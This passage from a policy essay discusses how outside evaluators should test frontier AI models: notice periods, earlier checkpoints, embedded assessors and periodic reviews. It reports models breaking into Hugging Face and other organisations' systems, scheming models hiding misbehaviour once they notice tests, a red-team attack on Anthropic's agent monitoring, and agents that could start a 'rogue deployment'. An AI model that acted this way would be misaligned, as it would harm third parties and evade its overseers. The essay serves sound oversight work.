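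Unlike the exemption in the European code, which lets the developer judge whether two models are similar, the fourth item requires the evaluator to agree. It also gives the evaluator ten business days with the model instead of none. The developer need not fear that the evaluator will always refuse, because an evaluator with too much work has good reason to agree when a model really is a minor update.

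The emergency rule is deliberately narrow. For example, if a company discovered that criminals were exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and that only its unreleased model could write a repair quickly, it could give the model to the engineers responsible for that software on the same day. The flaw would not justify opening the model to every subscriber.

The terms on disclosure and independence follow the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, but its conditions also suit outside tests. They include full editorial control for the evaluator, no payment that depends on the findings, and disclosure of the access the evaluator had. The ban on making future access depend on the findings goes further than the letter and answers Bak-Coleman's criticism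 of AEF-1, but it is hard to enforce because a developer can always find another reason not to invite an evaluator back.

A complete contract needs more than this clause. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends terms on access, security, independence and legal protection for the evaluator, and warns that the parties may not foresee every kind of access a test will need. The contract could name a person at the developer who must answer requests for further access within one business day, since waiting a week for an answer would use up a quarter of the evaluator's testing window.

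The clause specifies no fine, because an evaluator that sued a developer would have trouble proving how much money a lost week had cost it. The right to announce an early release is easier to use. This right works best if several evaluators have the same clause, so that the developer cannot escape criticism by dropping the first one to speak out.

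## Testing earlier and more often instead of just before release

A notice period is counted back from a release, so it gives evaluators no time with a model that a company uses only internally. It may also start too late for a model that is released. Under a 20-day rule, evaluators would have started work on Claude Mythos Preview ten business days after Anthropic's own staff did.

METR argued in January 2025 that developers should not wait until just before release to test powerful AI models, because a model can do harm before it has any customers. Testing just before release suits cars and toys, because their main danger is to the customer. But before an AI model is released, thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it in secret, and it may pursue goals its developer did not intend, either in training or while staff are using it. METR wanted developers to forecast a model's dangerous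 abilities before training it, and to test for them before widespread internal use at the latest. It thought pre-release tests were still likely to be necessary, because they can prevent outsiders from misusing a model.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in a post that Axios quoted in July 2026: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. His argument is convincing for harm that a model does by itself, but not for misuse by the public. The flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards, for example, became urgent because anyone could use the model.

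### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios reported that this happened during safety testing, but Willison suspected that it happened during training, because a later timeline of the incident starts on 7 May with a training run for an experimental model. Either way, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, a test of the finished model shortly before launch would have come too late.

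Other companies had similar incidents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and news reports in August described a comparable case at Meta.

These incidents are a reason to test earlier, but they also show that testing can be dangerous. UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed that outside evaluators can have the same problem. An evaluator that gets a model months before release needs to contain it at least as well as the developer does.

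### How each alternative changes the time available

| Method | When evaluators work | Effect on their time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | During training, then briefly on the final version | Adds weeks without moving the launch |
| Standing access | Whenever a new version is ready | Saves days of contract and connection work |
| Review before internal use | Before most staff get the model | Sets an earlier deadline, with more time afterwards |
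| Assessors inside the company | For weeks or months, or permanently | No longer depends on a launch date |
| Periodic reviews | On fixed dates | Guarantees time, though perhaps not when a new model appears |
| Tests after release | While the public uses the model | Removes the deadline, but gives no time before first use |

### Earlier checkpoints

Evaluators can test checkpoints from the middle of training without delaying the release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The evaluator can give the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or get access to the checkpoints and investigate surprising results itself. Apollo considers direct access more useful, but thinks developers could start running outsiders' tests right away.

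Testing an early checkpoint may also reveal scheming that the final version would hide. Apollo reasons that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure to understand. One of these conditions may not yet hold early in training. Apollo is very uncertain about this, and acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in real use.

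There is better evidence that models change in relevant ways during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested in 2% of cases at the start of one stage of training and in more than 20% by the end. An evaluator with a checkpoint from before that rise could run the same scenarios on it and on the later version, and see whether the version that mentions tests more often also behaves better.

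A fall in bad behaviour is hard to interpret, because training may have removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it. So Apollo also wants developers to share a record of the problems they noticed during training and what they did about them. If a developer saw alarming reasoning and responded by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, a clean final test would be less reassuring.

### Comparing an early start with a week at the end

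Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two schedules. Under the early schedule, it gets three weeks with an earlier checkpoint and three business days with the final version. Under the late schedule, it gets only the final version, for five business days. The evaluator has the same 100 tasks and capacity as in the earlier example, so a full pass takes five days.

On the early schedule, the evaluator can spend the first week connecting to the model, repairing its tests and working on elicitation. A full pass started on the second Monday morning finishes on Saturday morning, and a complete repeat finishes the following Thursday morning, leaving two days to finish reading the results. When the final version arrives on the fourth Monday, the evaluator can run 40 of the tasks in 48 hours and use Wednesday to check the results and report.

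On the late schedule, the evaluator spends Monday connecting and doing trial runs, and Friday reading and writing. That leaves 72 hours, from Tuesday morning to Friday morning, which is enough for 60 tasks with little elicitation and no repeat. The evaluator runs 20 more tasks on the version the public will get, but knows much less about how to bring out the model's abilities.

| Possible problem | Early schedule | Late schedule |
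|---|---|---|
| An ability that appears only with a better scaffold | Has a good chance of finding it | Will probably miss it |
| Bad behaviour that later training hides | May find it | Will probably miss it |
| A large rise in ability late in training | Will probably notice it if it affects the 40 tasks | Can measure the new level, but has nothing to compare it with |
| A danger that is new in the final version and affects other tasks | Will miss it | May find it among the extra 20 tasks |
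| A flaw in the final safeguards | Has three days to look | Has five days to look |
| Harm during internal use before the evaluator had access | Cannot prevent it | Cannot prevent it |

A three-day test can reveal a big change but not a small one. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the final version of o1-preview scored higher than the near-final version. A rise that large would probably show up in the 240 attempts at the 40 tasks, but a rise of five percentage points could easily look like chance. The evaluator and developer should agree beforehand which results on the final version would lead to a longer test.

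The early schedule delays the launch less, because the developer waits three business days after finishing the model instead of five. But it takes 18 business days of the evaluator's time, more than three times as many as the late schedule. The early schedule is the better choice if the developer changes little after the earlier checkpoint. If the last stage of training changes the model substantially, three days are too few, and the evaluator should ask for at least the full week with the finished model in addition to the early testing.

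### Standing access and reviews before internal use

An evaluator with standing access keeps a signed contract and a working connection between launches, so it can start testing each new version as soon as it is ready. In the invented example at the start, standing access would have given the evaluator nine business days for testing instead of six, with the same launch date, if the developer had a version worth testing on Monday the 1st.

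A review before internal use moves the first deadline to the day the developer's own staff get the model. The developer can then still stop or restrict the model without disappointing customers. It will want the review to be short, though, since its researchers are waiting. The most worrying behaviour may appear only after the review, as it did with Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. In the example above, 24 hours would be enough for only 20 of the 100 tasks. Such a review can therefore catch obvious dangers but can't replace monitoring and further tests.

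OpenAI introduced staged reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. If outside evaluators could submit findings to the first review, they could influence the decision well before launch. They would need access before that review, so an agreement should specify how many days in advance they get it, as it would for a release.

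### Assessors inside the company

Some risks depend on the company as much as on the model. Whether an AI agent could do damage inside Anthropic, for example, depends partly on who or what monitors it, which an evaluator can't learn by questioning the model. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents.

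METR (2026) describes the first one, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered his questions. He found several new weaknesses, one of which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. METR concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

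Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but not all of them. He was reassured that the models were bad at planning attacks. When he asked them to tell good plans from bad ones, the best model was right 59% of the time, only a little better than guessing, while a human expert got about 90% on a smaller set. But much of his confidence depended on the models not knowing how the monitoring worked. A later model that learned these details could be more dangerous even if Anthropic's monitoring stayed the same.

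One person carried out the assessment over three weeks, and it covered only part of one company's systems. Rein's full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a problem.

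How long such work will take is also hard to predict. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved, but they needed six. Their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000, and they still could not put questions to the model involved.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that assessors should be inside AI companies all the time, because models and safeguards change too quickly for the results of a single visit to stay valid. It cites American nuclear power plants, which each have at least two resident government inspectors. It recommends that assessors examine the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment, and that they publish detailed reports at least every three months. Where there are too few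 qualified people for this, it accepts repeated visits as a temporary solution.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme with four outside organisations on 16 November. By then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to host embedded evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 85 business days, compared with the three Apollo had to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

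Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for the other two. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can test checkpoints from that run and set its own priorities. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that the programme as a whole falls short of the "employee-level access" OpenAI had promised.

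Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seemed able to talk to its employees, and that none could read its internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to more staff.

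EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions may leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect this. Apollo would then have enough time in the four months, but too little access to finish the work. Readers should be able to tell if this happens, because Apollo has kept the right to explain publicly what it could not assess.

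### Reviews on fixed dates and tests after release

A review every three months is easier to staff than one that begins whenever a developer finishes a model, because the evaluator can reserve people in advance. The developer also can't avoid the review by launching quietly. But at the pace of Anthropic's Opus releases, a model could come out and be replaced before the next review.

Reviews also take time to publish, and a developer may announce a new model in the meantime. METR released its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A developer and evaluator can reduce this problem by agreeing to an extra review whenever there is a much more capable model, a serious incident or a change in safeguards.

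A review can also cover several companies at once, allowing comparisons that a test tied to one company's launch would not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine AI agents that developers were using internally. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission.

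After release, evaluators have no launch deadline and can test the product that customers use. UK AISI suggests testing again when a developer gives a model new tools, such as web search, or when other people find ways to make it more capable, since no evaluator could have tested these changes before launch. Later tests can protect future users of a hosted model, because the developer can still restrict it or improve its safeguards. They are much less useful for models with downloadable weights.

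### When early results no longer hold

Developers keep changing their models, so customers may learn little about a model released in May from a clean test result in March, yet the developer could still quote that result in the system card. An alarming result can be just as misleading if the developer has since fixed the problem.

Early testing is useful even after its results are out of date, because the evaluator keeps its repaired tests, its scaffold and its knowledge of how the model fails, all of which save time on the final version. But the evaluator should publish an early result only with the date and checkpoint, and should not present it as a finding about the released model without repeating the most important tests on that model.

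Assessments of a company's safeguards go out of date in the same way. Rein expected that security improvements Anthropic was already working on would block one of the scenarios he described. As of December, his findings are better evidence of what an embedded assessor can discover than of how safe Anthropic's systems are.

### Security and independence

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside access, based on workshops and interviews with experts. Two apply especially to standing access: criminals may steal an evaluator's login details, and access may continue after the work has ended. An account left unused between launches is a particularly easy target because nobody is likely to notice a stranger using it. The developer can close accounts after each test and promise to reopen them within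 one business day. This preserves most of the time that standing access saves, since the contract and software are already in place.

Working in the developer's offices can be safer than connecting from outside, because evaluators can use company laptops and leave sensitive files in the building. This protects large collections of data well, but Apollo Research points out that it does not protect a valuable idea that fits into a few sentences, such as a new training method, because the evaluator will remember it. To protect such ideas, the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and perhaps a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor.

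Independence is harder to protect when assessors spend months among a company's staff. They may come to share the staff's assumptions, and an organisation with six people stationed at the company has more to lose from a dispute than one that had three days with a model. The evaluation organisation can have colleagues who have never been stationed there check the findings, or it can replace the assessors from time to time, although each new assessor then has to learn the company's systems.

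The company also controls much of the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is better than silence, but readers would learn only that something was missing. OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Contracts for ordinary pre-release tests could copy this protection.

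### Findings without a release to stop

A launch gives evaluators some influence because the company has to decide then whether to go ahead. If an assessor reports a weakness in the middle of training, when no launch decision is due, the company may acknowledge the report without acting on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

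Anthropic's one-day repair shows that a company may fix an easy problem without the pressure of a launch, but not that it would stop an expensive training run because of an outsider's doubts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that findings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if the response is inadequate, and in exceptional cases to the government. This route would be more effective if tied to decisions the company has to make anyway, such as whether to let all staff use a model or start the next stage of training. An agreement could require a written answer to all serious findings before each of these steps.

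### Adding to the notice period

Earlier testing should add to a notice period instead of replacing it. The release version still needs its own tests, especially of its safeguards, which may not exist until the last weeks before release.

Earlier access can nevertheless shorten the wait at the end. If evaluators have spent three weeks with a similar checkpoint, they may reasonably accept fewer days with the final version. The evaluators should decide this after seeing what has changed, because a developer in a hurry will be inclined to call any late change minor. Time they spend examining the developer's monitoring should not count towards the notice period, since they learn little from it about what a customer could do with the model.
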